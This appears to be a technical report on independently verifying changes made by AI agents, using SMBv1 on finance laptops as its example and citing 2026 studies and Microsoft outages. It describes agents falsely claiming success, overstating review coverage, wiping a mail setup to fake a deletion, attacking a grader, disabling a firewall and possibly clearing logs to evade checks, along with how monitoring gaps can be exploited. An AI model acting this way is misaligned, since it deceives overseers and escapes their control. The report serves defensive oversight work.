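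On a finance laptop, the evidence could be a restart time later than the agent's last command, with Windows fully started. The check can look for this every minute and read the SMBv1 settings once it appears. It also needs a deadline, since some laptops will never restart. Until then, a laptop that still shows the old value should count as unknown, not failed. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, use the same three verdicts (true, false and unknown) for agents' tool calls. Their software waits and reads again after an unknown verdict, and repeats the action only after a false one.

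### Repeating the check after restarts and policy refreshes

A change can take effect and then disappear because a restart loads an older setting or the management server sends a conflicting policy. For example, if the company once set an Intune policy to keep SMBv1 on for an old scanner, the agent's change turning SMBv1 off will last only until that policy applies again.

According to Microsoft, Windows laptops check in with Intune about every eight hours, and a laptop that is off or disconnected may have to wait for its next scheduled check-in. Newly enrolled laptops check in every three minutes at first, then every 15 minutes for two hours. A separate Windows feature, Config Refresh, reapplies policies the laptop has already received, even when it is offline. Packt's *Config Refresh* gives the default interval as 90 minutes, and CloudInfra's *Enable/Pause Config Refresh via Intune* reports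 that administrators can set it from 30 minutes to 24 hours.

A laptop that passes at 21:10 could therefore lose the change by 22:40 if this feature is on, or by about 05:10 if it depends on the normal check-in. The company should read the setting on each laptop once after the restart and again after the next policy refresh. For an early warning, staff can start a check-in by hand on a few laptops and read the setting straight afterwards. If SMBv1 comes back on, they should correct the policy before the agent tries again, or the agent and the policy will keep reversing each other's changes.

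Each result should include the time when the software read the laptop, because the result may appear in a report later. Microsoft warns that Intune's reports can take extra time to show a device's latest status, so a report that appears at 23:00 may describe the laptop as it was before its restart.

### How often to read

A technician, another tool or an attacker could still reverse the change at any time after the second reading. Some faults also appear only months later, without anyone changing a setting. If a reversal happens at a random moment and lasts until someone notices, the wait for the next reading is equally likely to be any length up to the full interval between readings, so it averages half that interval.

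| Time between readings | Average time a reversal goes unseen | Longest time | Readings per day for 2,000 laptops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 6,000 |
| 15 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 15 minutes | 192,000 |

Suppose 20 of the 2,000 laptops lose the change each week, and staff repair each one as soon as a reading shows the loss. With readings every eight hours, SMBv1 is on for an average of four hours on each affected laptop, for a total of 80 laptop-hours a week out of 336,000. With readings every 15 minutes, the total is 2.5 laptop-hours. The eight-hour interval is probably good enough for SMBv1, but four hours could be far too long for a setting that exposes customer data to the internet.

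Short reversals are easier to miss. If SMBv1 comes back on for one hour, readings every eight hours have a one in eight chance of catching it, while readings every 15 minutes will always catch it. If an agent turns off a firewall for ten minutes to get a command through, there is a good chance that even readings every 15 minutes will miss it. The log of the agent's commands is a more reliable way to detect such a change.

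The averages also assume that the timing of reversals is unrelated to the timing of readings, which is often false for scheduled policies. If the company reads a laptop every eight hours and a policy always reverses the change ten minutes after a reading, the fault goes unseen for 7 hours and 50 minutes each time. Tying some readings to the laptop's check-ins avoids this, and varying the times of the others makes them unlikely to keep missing the same event.

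## Getting evidence that does not depend on the agent or on one tool

If the company asks the agent whether SMBv1 is off on the 2,000 finance laptops, the agent will probably reply that the job is complete. It could give the same reply if it had skipped some laptops, misunderstood what it read, or used a tool that returned wrong values. To rule out these errors, the company needs evidence that doesn't pass through the agent, and preferably not through the agent's tools either.

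### What an agent's report is worth

Several studies from 2026 compare what agents reported with what they had done. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes two weeks in which twenty researchers tried to make AI agents fail. The agents had their own email accounts and computers. One researcher emailed a made-up password to an agent called Ash and later asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so it eventually wiped the mail setup on its own machine and claimed that the password was gone. Ash's owner then checked the mailbox on the email provider's website and found the message still there. Checking Ash's machine again would only have seemed to confirm that the email was gone.

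That study shows that agents make false reports, but not how often. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared agents' closing messages with the state of the database in 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations. The agents failed in 1,730 of them. In the airline and retail tasks, they claimed success in nearly half of the failures. Overall, they falsely claimed success in 616 conversations, or 6% of the total. Staff may come to trust an agent that is usually right and stop checking it.

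In the telecoms tasks, where the simulated customer could check the state independently, only 3% of failures involved false claims. Advani suggests that such checks may suppress false claims, but treats this as a hypothesis because only one set of tasks allowed them.

Newer models make the same kind of error on live systems. In *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) ran ten current models 3,000 times in total on repairing faults in applications running on Kubernetes. On tasks with more than one fault, agents made only part of the necessary repair in 595 runs, and in 549 of those they declared the repair complete. The checks passed in 15 of the 595.

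An agent can also be wrong after a genuine test. Fu and colleagues modified one task so that a hidden process restored the fault about once a second and no repair could last. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported that it had resolved the fault. Each time, it had tested the database with a write that succeeded just before the fault returned. Checks outside the agent's control rejected all 11 reports. The task was designed to test those checks, so this rate doesn't indicate how often agents are wrong in ordinary work.

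For a job on 2,000 laptops, the company also needs to know whether the agent read all of them. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review sets of files, including a Terraform configuration, and used the tool logs to see which files they had opened. The agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, they either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap, so more than half of all reports were misleading about coverage. The test was lenient, because one distinctive line was enough for a file to count as read. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

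When Smyth and colleagues required agents to delegate work to other agents, coverage rose, but most of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading. They also cite Anthropic's acknowledgement that its Opus 5 model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

The company can check coverage from the tool log, without asking the agent. If the log contains readings from 1,700 laptops and the agent reports on 2,000, the state of the other 300 is unknown.

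A report can also describe real work done in the wrong place. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that passed 225 tests, uploaded its code and reported "Done", but had put the code in the main project instead of the contributor's copy, where the request needed it. The equivalent here would be turning off SMBv1 on the wrong laptops.

Agents also leave things out of their reports. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) describes a test in which the same observer answered the same questions about a task twice, once from the agent's full working record and once from its reports to the user. Across 37 tasks, the observer recovered much less information from the reports, a gap of 40.7 percentage points. The missing information could include failed attempts and workarounds, such as turning off a firewall for ten minutes.

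The agent's report is still useful as a list of things to look into, especially if the agent admits a problem. But the report shouldn't change the verdict on a laptop from unknown to pass.

### Degrees of independence

The company can get a second reading in several ways, and each one exposes different faults.

| Source of the second reading | Agent never read the laptop | Agent misread the output | Tool returned a wrong value | Laptop's own software gave a wrong value |
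|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same agent runs the same command again | Sometimes | Sometimes | Rarely | No |
| Another model runs the same command | Yes | Usually | Rarely | No |
| A separate program uses another route | Yes | Yes | Usually | Only if the route avoids that software |
| The laptop signs its reading | Yes, because the signature is missing | Only if someone rereads the signed output | Only if the tool altered the output after signing | No |

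Asking the same agent to check again takes little effort and can catch a skipped laptop or a command that failed by chance. But the agent starts from the same understanding of the task. If it treats the status command as covering all of SMBv1, it will run that command again and get the same incomplete answer.

Another model may notice that the command doesn't cover the client component, but it is less useful if it sees only the first agent's record of the work. Advani asked five models to judge from such records whether the customer-service agents had succeeded. Given a random false success and a random real one, the best judge rated the false one as more suspicious 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Giving the judges the full task specification didn't improve on that.

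The judges, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, tended to accept confident language as evidence of completion. When each method could flag 10% of conversations, a simple program that counted words and phrases found 72% of the false successes. The best judge found 13%, though current models may well do better. Half of the program's flags were false alarms, and rewriting honest admissions of failure in a confident style changed its answer in 20–25% of cases. Advani recommends comparing agents' claims directly with the system's state when the stakes are high.

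A separate program can do that comparison. On a finance laptop, it could check whether the SMBv1 client driver is running, using its own credentials and a script that the agent can't edit. To avoid relying on the laptop's reporting software, a test machine on the office network can try to open a file on the laptop over SMBv1. A successful attempt proves that the server component is on. A failed one is weaker evidence that it is off, because a firewall may have blocked the connection. The client component needs a different test, in which the laptop tries to connect to a server that accepts only SMBv1.

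The agent must not be able to reach the checking program. In an early version of the tasks that Fu and colleagues built, which left out some of the submission requirements, Claude Opus 5 attacked the grader by running its own code on it instead of completing the task. An agent with administrator rights on the company's management server could likewise edit even a well-designed checking script stored there.

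### How RIVA requires more than one reading

An agent often can't tell that a tool is broken. *RIVA* (Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues, 2026) describes, for example, a tool that tests whether a machine is reachable by looking up its address in a fixed list and sending a test message there. If the network has since given that address to a different machine, the tool returns a normal answer about the wrong machine.

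The RIVA system is meant to detect drift even when some tools return wrong results. It divides the work between two AI agents, a verifier and a tool-writing agent, which share a history of readings.

1. The verifier picks one property from the specification, such as "machine 1 is reachable".
2. It looks in the history for earlier readings of that property.
3. If there are fewer than K readings, where K is a number set in advance, it asks the tool-writing agent for another.
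4. The tool-writing agent looks at what the history already contains and writes a command that tests the property differently. It runs the command and corrects it if it fails.
5. It adds the command, the output and a short interpretation to the history.
6. The verifier reaches a conclusion only when the history holds K readings from K different tools.

With K set to 2, RIVA might test whether a machine is reachable with both a ping and an ordinary message. To read an application's logs, it might use the Kubernetes command and then open the log files on the machine. A fault that breaks the Kubernetes command probably won't affect the files. If the verifier drops a property before it has K readings, RIVA treats the property as neither proven nor disproven.

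Abuzakuk and colleagues tested RIVA on AIOpsLab, a Microsoft Research benchmark that runs cloud applications, introduces faults and tests whether an agent can detect, locate or explain them. They compared RIVA with a single ReAct agent, a common type that alternates between reasoning and using tools. In some runs, they made either the log tool or the tool for metrics (measurements such as processor load) return nothing, without an error message. They ran each task five times, with at most 45 steps per run.

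| System | All tools working | Log tool broken | Metrics tool broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 28.0% | 25.9% | 28.6% |
| RIVA, K=1 | 27.7% | 24.8% | 29.0% |
| RIVA, K=2 | 43.8% | 46.7% | 53.3% |
| RIVA, K=3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The gain with working tools is more likely to have come from requiring a second reading, perhaps in combination with dividing the work between two agents, than from the division alone. Abuzakuk and colleagues attribute most of the gain to the division, because the verifier no longer had to deal with failed commands. But RIVA with K=1 also had two agents and did no better than the single agent.

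The table is weaker evidence that RIVA copes with broken tools. Breaking a tool barely changed the single agent's average, so RIVA had little damage to prevent, and RIVA scored higher with a broken tool than with working ones. With only five runs of each task, chance may account for some of these differences. The results for locating faults are less favourable to RIVA, whose accuracy halved from 40% to 20% when tools were broken. The single agent's accuracy also halved, from 22.2% to 11.1%, with a broken log tool.

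A broken tool sometimes helped the single agent. Its score on the detection tasks rose from 50% to 62.5% when the log tool returned nothing. According to Abuzakuk and colleagues, the agent ignored the empty logs and used the metrics, which were shorter and easier to interpret. More data can therefore make an agent's conclusion worse, so a check should collect only the readings it needs.

RIVA with K=3 scored zero because AIOpsLab rarely offered a third way to test the same property. The tool-writing agent kept trying to create one, and 77% of runs reached the 45-step limit. Abuzakuk and colleagues suggest that RIVA should instead continue with lower confidence when it runs out of ways to test a property. For a post-change check, the company should work out in advance how many ways each setting can be tested. If one of them is unavailable, the check can save the readings it has and mark the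 laptop's status as unknown.

Even RIVA's best score, 53.3%, is far too low for a check that runs without supervision. RIVA used gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in 2025, and newer models would probably do better. In trials by Fu and colleagues, the best configuration passed 64.3% of the time, but the two figures aren't comparable because those tasks required agents to repair systems as well as diagnose them.

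The AIOpsLab tasks also involve diagnosing what has gone wrong in an application, which takes much more interpretation than checking a laptop setting against a change record. An ordinary program can do the laptop check without a model. RIVA's rule would still be useful there, because a program can also withhold a pass until two different ways of checking the laptop give the same result.

Returning nothing is a fairly mild fault because an empty answer is suspicious. A tool that returned "off" for every laptop would be harder to detect. If two readings disagree, something is wrong, but the company can't tell which is right from those readings alone. CrossCheck could take a vote because it had five estimates of each link's traffic. With only two readings, the company should treat the result as unknown when they disagree and have someone check the laptop.

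The second reading didn't make RIVA slower. With working tools, RIVA never took more than 17 steps, while a third of the single agent's runs used all 45. Its largest run used 38,000 tokens (the units of text a model processes), compared with 78,000 for the single agent.

### How shared causes limit a second reading

RIVA relies on the assumption that two different tools are unlikely to fail in the same way. If that is wrong, a second reading adds almost no value.

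Suppose two readings each miss 5% of the laptops on which SMBv1 is still on. If the misses are independent, both readings miss 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, of those laptops. Out of 200 faulty laptops, one reading would miss 10 on average, and both would miss 0.5, or one laptop in every two jobs of that size.

Now suppose that 2 of the 5 percentage points come from a shared cause. For example, both routes may get their data from the same reporting software, which sometimes sends old values. Whenever that happens, both readings miss the fault. Let m be the share of faults that each reading misses and s the share that both miss because of the shared cause. If the remaining misses are independent, the share that both readings miss is

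s + (m − s)² / (1 − s).

With m at 0.05 and s at 0.02, this comes to 0.0209, or about 2.1%. The pair now misses about 4 of the 200 faulty laptops, roughly eight times as many as independent readings would. A third reading with the same weakness would hardly reduce that number.

| Number of readings | Faults missed with no shared cause | With 1 point shared | With 2 points shared |
|---|---|---|---|
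| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 1.16% | 2.09% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 1.01% | 2.00% |

If 2 percentage points of each reading's miss rate come from a shared cause, adding a third reading lowers the proportion of faults missed from 2.09% to 2.00%. Keeping two readings and removing half of the shared cause lowers it to 1.16%. The company should therefore look for what its readings have in common before it adds more.

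On the finance laptops, the readings could share any of these:

- the finance list, so that neither route reads a laptop missing from it
- the reporting software, or a central database that it fills
- the script that converts "off", 0 and 4 into one form
- the moment of reading, as when the agents tested a database just before the fault returned
- the change record, if it omits the client component

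Using two AI models doesn't remove any of these. The models may also share habits, since developers train many models on similar text.

The company can estimate the shared part by creating faults on purpose. Suppose staff turn SMBv1 on in 100 different ways on spare laptops, and each route misses 5. Independent routes would both miss about one fault in 400. If both miss the same two faults out of 100, coincidence is an unlikely explanation, because independent routes would overlap that much less than 3% of the time. Staff can then examine those two faults to find out what the routes share. The test covers only the kinds of fault that somebody thought to create, so the true overlap may be larger.

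Staff should also run the check on laptops they know are configured correctly, because a useless check that rejects everything would still catch every planted fault. For each of their 20 tasks, Fu and colleagues required the check to accept a scripted correct repair and reject a run in which nothing was done.

More readings also mean more false alarms if any single mismatch counts as a failure. If each reading wrongly flags 1% of the 1,800 correct laptops, one reading produces 18 false alarms and two independent ones produce about 36. This is another reason to treat a disagreement between readings as unknown, so that most of those 36 laptops are checked again before the agent tries to repair settings that were already right.

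### What a signed reading shows

A separate reading is less useful if the agent can alter it before the company sees it. A digital signature makes such changes detectable. The machine that takes the reading uses a private key to compute a signature from the data. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't produce a new one. If somebody changes "on" to "off" in the reading, the signature no longer matches the data.

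*VIRP* (Howard, 2026) proposes such a scheme for AI agents that manage networks. It is an internet draft, a document that an individual can submit to the organisation that publishes internet standards. It isn't a standard, and this version expired in September 2026. Howard's company sells a product based on the proposal.

In VIRP, the agent has no direct connection to the routers. It sends requests to a separate machine, the observation node, which holds the passwords. The observation node runs the command on the router and signs the output together with the device's identity, the time and the command. The agent receives the signed reading and the public key, so it can check that a reading is genuine but cannot forge one. Each record is numbered and linked to the previous one, so deletions can be detected. After every authorised change, the observation node reads the device again and compares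 the result with the expected outcome.

Howard tested the system on a laboratory network of 35 routers, a firewall and other equipment, and it read every device in under three minutes. Nobody tried to fabricate a reading during that test. In separate software tests, the system rejected forged and altered signatures, as any sound signature method should. It is harder to say whether an agent could get around the observation node. That depends on firewalls and on where the company keeps its passwords.

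The observation node is also a single point of failure, since it reads devices, approves changes and carries them out. An attacker who controls it could make an unauthorised change and sign a false reading to hide it. Howard proposes that a later version use three separate machines to approve changes, carry them out and read the devices, so that the machine that makes a change does not also check the result.

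The signature shows which key holder reported the reading and that nobody altered it afterwards, but not that the reading is true. If the observation node ran the usual status command on a finance laptop, it would correctly sign the answer "off", but the client component could still be on. A compromised laptop could also give the node a false answer, and the signature on it would still be valid.

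### Hardware attestation

Attestation is a way to check a device that may misreport its own condition. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), an informational document rather than a standard, sets out the general design. A device, called the attester, produces evidence about its condition. A verifier compares that evidence with reference values, which describe the condition the device should be in. A relying party, such as the program that decides whether a laptop may join the office network, then acts on the verifier's result.

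Birkholz and colleagues stress that the part of the device under examination must not be able to give false information to the part that collects the evidence. Each layer of software therefore normally measures the next one before starting it, instead of reporting on itself. The first layer is code that is hard to change. The evidence must also be tied to the right device, because a compromised laptop could otherwise present a healthy laptop's evidence as its own.

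*Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules* (Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, 2024) applies this to routers, switches and firewalls. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a chip that protects keys and stores measurements.

1. As the router starts, each piece of software computes a hash of the next piece, which is a short code that changes if the software changes.
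2. It writes the hash to a log and sends it to the TPM before starting that piece.
3. The TPM combines the new hash with the value it already holds, and stores the hash of the two together.
4. A separate verifier later asks for the log and for the TPM's final value, which the TPM signs with a key that never leaves it.
5. The verifier repeats the calculation from the log. If it gets the same final value, the log is genuine, and it can compare each hash with the reference values.

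Malicious software that starts during this process can edit the log, but the router has already sent the software's hash to the TPM, so the edited log will no longer produce the signed value. This protection depends on the early layers measuring accurately, because a TPM doesn't inspect anything itself. As Birkholz and colleagues point out, another component has to send it the measurements.

Attestation of this kind shows which software a device started. Fedorkow and colleagues do not cover continuous measurement of a running system. On a finance laptop, a similar process could show that genuine Windows started at 21:06. That would make the laptop's later report of its SMBv1 setting more believable, but the company would still have to read the setting. If someone turned SMBv1 back on at 22:30, the measurements from 21:06 would not show it.

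## What a matching state does not show

Suppose every reading from the finance laptops is accurate and recent, reached the company without passing through the agent, and matches the change record. If the inventory listed the right machines, the company knows their settings are the ones it authorised. It still doesn't know whether those settings fix the problem, or what else happened that evening.

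### When the authorised setting is the wrong remedy

A repair can match its record exactly and leave the original fault in place. *IaC-Guard-V* (Chauhan, 2026) gives an example from Terraform. Checkov, a program that scans configuration files for insecure settings, flagged missing disk encryption in a file describing cloud servers. When asked to fix the file, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed a different line, so that the servers would no longer receive public internet addresses.

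Turning off the servers' public addresses looks like a sensible security improvement, and a busy reviewer might approve it. The change record would then contain "public address: off", the servers would have no public addresses, and the check would report a match even though the disks were still unencrypted.

Chauhan collected 70 faulty files from Checkov's test suite, 50 for Terraform and 20 for Kubernetes, each chosen for breaking a different rule. Three models each tried to repair every file in three ways, making 630 runs. With the plain prompt, the model learned only that the file contained a security fault. The structured prompt added the rule, the affected item and the line numbers, and required an answer in a fixed format. The third method started with the structured prompt and, if the repair failed, gave the model the test results and up to two more attempts.

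Each repair went through four layers of verification:

1. Can Checkov still parse the file?
2. Has the original finding disappeared?
3. Are there any new findings?
4. How much of the file changed?

A repair had to pass the first three. Chauhan measured the fourth but set no limit on it. The table gives the share of Terraform repairs that passed.

| Method | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
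|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 46% | 44% | 50% |
| Structured prompt | 34% | 32% | 42% |
| Test results and retries | 92% | 68% | 70% |

All 450 Terraform repairs were valid Terraform, so the first layer found no errors. The Kubernetes files were easier to repair, and both Claude models repaired all 20 with every method. But Llama 4 Maverick repaired nine of them with the plain prompt, and nine of its 20 attempts introduced a new fault.

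The low scores probably overstate how often a model picks the wrong remedy. The plain prompt did not specify which fault to fix. With the structured prompt, a model could fix the specified item and still fail, because Checkov found the same fault in another item in the file. Chauhan suggests this as one reason the extra detail made the Terraform results worse, and errors caused by the required format as the other. Even so, most of the failed repairs would have passed a check that only tested whether the new lines were in place.

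A company can check whether a change fixed the fault by rerunning the test that found it. If a security scanner reported SMBv1 on the finance laptops, the company should run the same scanner after the change and also compare the settings with the record.

The scanner shouldn't replace the comparison, however. In a file that describes several servers, an agent could pass Chauhan's first three layers by deleting the faulty server, since Checkov would have nothing left to flag. Chauhan also acknowledges that rewriting an entire file to fix one setting would pass. A comparison with the change record would expose both changes. Neither method would find a fault that Checkov has no rule for, and Chauhan used no other scanner.

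### When correct settings do not produce the right behaviour

A network's behaviour depends on how the settings of many devices interact, so it is hard to predict from the settings alone. *NetConfArena* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested agents on how the network behaved after they configured it.

The 96 task templates are based on router manuals, tutorials and practice exercises. Each has a goal in ordinary language, such as sending traffic for one range of addresses along a particular path. The agent works on an emulated network of virtual machines running the router makers' own software. It has up to 20 turns to read configurations, send commands, run diagnostic commands, wait, and submit its work. Hidden tests then run diagnostic commands on the routers and compare the results with the goal, for example by checking which neighbour a router now uses for certain traffic.

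Each template had five versions, with different addresses and other details, for a total of 480 tasks. Liu and colleagues ran four models on every task, with extended reasoning on and off, for a total of 3,840 runs. They also scored how closely each agent's changes matched the text of a reference solution. The score combines the share of the agent's changes that appear in the reference with the share of the reference that the agent reproduced, and a perfect match scores 1.

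| Model | Extended reasoning | Average share of tests passed | Tasks with every test passed | Text match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 33.7% | 4.6% | 0.508 |
| Qwen3-32B | Off | 65.6% | 23.3% | 0.684 |
| Qwen3-32B | On | 72.8% | 42.1% | 0.682 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | On | 86.2% | 73.8% | 0.692 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Off | 96.1% | 85.2% | 0.796 |

The middle three rows have almost the same text match, but the share of tasks completed ranges from 23.3% to 73.8%. One missing line can stop a route from working, and quite different commands can produce the same route. Despite its average of 96.1%, even the best agent left about one task in seven with at least one failed test.

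These results don't show that a network malfunctions when its settings match the reference solution exactly, because Liu and colleagues had already confirmed that every reference solution worked in the emulator. But a company usually writes a change record for a network that nobody has emulated. If whoever writes the record misunderstands how two routers interact, the agent can apply every line correctly and traffic will still go the wrong way.

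Behaviour tests also have gaps. Liu and colleagues tested for unwanted behaviour only where the goal explicitly prohibited it, so a configuration could pass every test and still send routes to networks that should never receive them. In one failed run, an agent replaced the addresses it had been given with its own coherent scheme. A simple test of whether the sites could reach one another might well have passed, but a comparison with a record that listed the addresses would have failed.

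It also matters where a test runs from. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) uses the term "gray failure" for faults that a system's users experience while its own monitoring shows no problem. The paper draws on incidents in Microsoft's Azure cloud and identifies the underlying problem as a difference between what users and monitoring can observe. A monitor might send a short message every few seconds and get a reply each time, over a connection that fails on large files.

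The reporting software on a finance laptop contacts the management server, not the finance file server, so it would report the laptop as healthy even if the employee could no longer open a spreadsheet. The change record rightly requires the laptop to open a test file on the file server. The test should use a file of realistic size and an ordinary employee's account, because an administrator's account might open a file that the employee's could not.

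### The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026

If an employee's account can open a large file at 21:10, we know only that the laptop works at that time. The change may still have left a latent defect, which is a fault that is already present but has no visible effect until conditions change, perhaps on a busy morning months later.

Microsoft 365 had such a defect in its gateway servers, which handle connections to Exchange Online (Microsoft's email service) and other services. According to iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage*, the defect came from a fix Microsoft had written specifically for these servers. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) confirms that standard Windows installations did not have it.

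| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2026 | Microsoft begins deploying the fix, which reaches gateway servers worldwide over several weeks |
| July to November | The fix runs for more than three months without visible trouble |
| 12 November, 01:07 | An automated system moves Teams traffic onto the gateways that also serve Exchange Online, while about 14% of their capacity is offline |
| 16:20 | Servers start to fail as North American traffic peaks |
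| 19:20 | Microsoft works out that the problem is the number of unavailable servers, not a surge in traffic |
| 13 November, 07:20 | Engineers reverse the July change on part of the capacity |
| 16:10 | The disruption ends after 23 hours and 50 minutes |
| 14 November, 04:15 | Microsoft declares the incident resolved |

The defect was lock contention, which occurs when many tasks wait for the same lock. A lock lets only one task at a time use a shared resource. The contention used up processor time and memory on the gateway servers until they stopped responding. Microsoft's systems then sent their connections to the remaining servers, which also became overloaded. According to Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna, more than 80% of the gateway's servers were unresponsive in less than two hours. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026), which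 summarises the final report, applies that figure only to North America.

According to the final report, reduced capacity, the Teams traffic and the North American peak together triggered the defect. The report attributes the reduced capacity to planned maintenance, whereas Lamanna had earlier blamed an unrelated issue from the previous day. Either way, Microsoft considers the combination within the normal operating range and says it would not have caused disruption without the defect.

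AI did not cause the Microsoft outage. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) quotes Microsoft's statement that it was "a technical issue not related to cyber or AI", and El Cronista reports that the company's review also ruled out AI tools. The case still applies to changes made by AI agents, because a latent defect doesn't depend on who made the change.

A check in July that compared the servers with the authorised change would very probably have passed, since the fix was meant to be there. So would a simple test of whether the servers could carry traffic. Microsoft had run load tests, but with different traffic patterns and on older machines with fewer processor cores. Testing on weaker hardware is usually cautious, but it can miss lock contention, because a machine with more cores can have more tasks competing for the lock at the same moment.

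Three months of trouble-free operation is also weaker evidence than it seems. In an invented example, maintenance reduces capacity on one day in 20, Teams traffic moves on one day in 50, and the traffic peak comes every day. If the first two are independent, all three coincide and cause a failure on one day in 1,000. A team that watched the servers for 100 days would have about a 90% chance of seeing no failure, but the chance of at least one within a year would be about 31%. Checking the servers' settings every 15 minutes wouldn't change these probabilities.

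The team could create the combination on purpose if it knew which conditions to combine, but 20 conditions that might matter make 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible groups of three. A sensible shortlist would start with events that already happen, such as losing a seventh of the servers during the busiest hour. Microsoft's *MO1329260* (2026) gives a similar cause for a smaller incident in June. A change to a cache's configuration required moving work to other machines, which ran short of processor time and memory as European traffic rose towards its peak. For four hours, some users had trouble setting up additional sign-in security.

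The delay made the November defect harder to repair as well as harder to find. Lamanna explained that Microsoft's usual tools for reversing a change could not quickly undo one that was several months old. Engineers had to take each server out of service, restart it, apply the update, restart it again and return it to use. Waiting traffic overwhelmed the first servers to return, and they failed again. Business Today's *Microsoft sets 1 hour recovery goal after historic outage*, which draws on a Reuters report about internal memos, adds that engineers exchanged more than 11,000 messages in 11 chats, and that diagnostic information they needed was scattered across several systems.

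A company should therefore keep its change records and saved readings in one place that staff can search, long after a change has passed its checks. Somebody may need the record of the SMBv1 job in February, for example, even though its authorisation ends at midnight.

A second fault, which Lamanna did not describe, made the outage global by disabling the barriers between groups of gateway servers that should have contained the failure. Safety mechanisms can have defects of their own, which may stay hidden until someone needs the mechanism. TechRadar's *Here's why your Microsoft Office stopped working this week* describes an earlier case at Microsoft, in 2020. The company normally sends a change first to a test group with no customer data, then to further groups over several days. A latent defect made the deployment system misread the instructions and send a change to every group at once.

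After the November outage, Microsoft plans to divide the gateway's capacity into smaller zones and to change how Teams traffic moves after a failure, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026). Smaller zones should limit how many people the next latent defect affects, but they won't reveal the defect.

### Harm that leaves the settings unchanged

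A change that the agent reverses between readings, like the firewall turned off for ten minutes, can do harm that outlasts it. For example, an agent that needs to move a file might open a folder on a finance laptop to everyone on the office network at 21:05 and close it at 21:15. Anyone on the network could copy the contents in the meantime and keep the copies after the folder is closed.

One of the successful runs that Liu and colleagues describe contains a milder example. The agent had to stop a router called Eason from reaching a range of addresses. It put the rule on the wrong router, which left a third router, Aria, without a route to those addresses while Eason could still reach them. The agent waited 30 seconds, noticed the mistake from its diagnostic commands and removed the rule. The final network passed every hidden test. In a real company, people behind Aria could have lost access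 in the meantime, and the tests were not designed to measure such temporary effects.

A command can also do damage that isn't visible in the setting it changes. Petri's *Microsoft 365 Outage Caused by WAN Router IP Address Change, Says Microsoft* describes an outage of more than four hours in January 2023, which Microsoft's engineers traced to a command connected with a change to one router's address. Reading that address back could show whether the router had the intended value, but not what the command had done to the rest of the network. Microsoft responded by blocking high-impact commands on its network devices, which restricts the action instead of checking the result.

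An agent can copy data without changing any setting. While investigating a fault, it may open a payroll file, and the file's contents then become part of the text the model works from, possibly on another company's servers. Passwords can be exposed in the same way. In the PocketOS case, the agent found a powerful token in a file unrelated to its task. If it had stopped there, no setting would have changed, but the token would no longer have been secret.

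Deleted logs are also easy to miss, because the SMBv1 record allows new log entries and the simplest way to implement this is to ignore the logs altogether. An agent could then clear them without failing the check, and so remove the local evidence of its other actions. The record should allow additions to the logs but not deletions, and each laptop should send a copy of every entry to a server that the agent can't reach.

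### Two authorised changes that conflict

The same run on the emulated network shows how one wanted setting can displace another. The agent had added a rule to a router called Core to make one of its routes look longer to Aria. It then added the misplaced rule about Eason to the same connection, in the same direction. Core could hold only one such rule there, so it replaced the first with the second and gave no error message.

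If two separate change records had authorised those rules, a check against the second record would have passed, and so would a check against the first if it had run before the second change. To find such a conflict, the company has to reread the settings in every record still meant to be in force, not only the latest.

When the check tests that everything else is unchanged, it also has to allow for changes authorised in other records. If another team makes an authorised change to the laptops' power settings at 21:30, a check that uses only the SMBv1 record will report it as unauthorised. The check should consult all current records and match the change to the right one. It should also confirm who made the change, because the other team's permission to alter the power settings doesn't extend to the SMBv1 agent.

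Conflicts between different settings are harder to detect, because neither change overwrites the other. Suppose one record turns off SMBv1 on the finance laptops, and another moves the department's archive to an old storage device that supports only SMBv1. Both changes go through and the settings match both records, but nobody in finance can open the archive. Whichever change came first probably also passed its behaviour test, because the conflict did not exist yet.

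Reviewing every pair of changes soon becomes impractical because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of changes. Fifty changes in one night form 1,225 pairs. It takes less work to write down a few conditions that all changes must respect, such as "finance staff can open the archive", and test them after each change. Fifty changes then require 50 rounds of tests. It also helps to apply the changes one at a time where possible, so that a failed test points to the change that caused it.

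### How far other evidence can fill the gaps

Careful organisations are unlikely to rely on checking settings alone. They can also test behaviour, keep logs of what the agent did and continue monitoring after the change. These measures catch many of the faults above, although some reveal harm only after it has happened.

| Fault | Does comparing settings detect it? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
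| A command failed, or an unauthorised change is still in place | Yes, if the check reads that setting | Nothing more needed |
| A later change replaced an earlier one | Yes, if the check rereads the earlier record's settings | Nothing more needed |
| The authorised setting leaves the original fault in place | Only with an added test | Repeating the scan that found the fault |
| The settings are right but staff can't work | Only with an added test | Doing an ordinary task from an employee's account |
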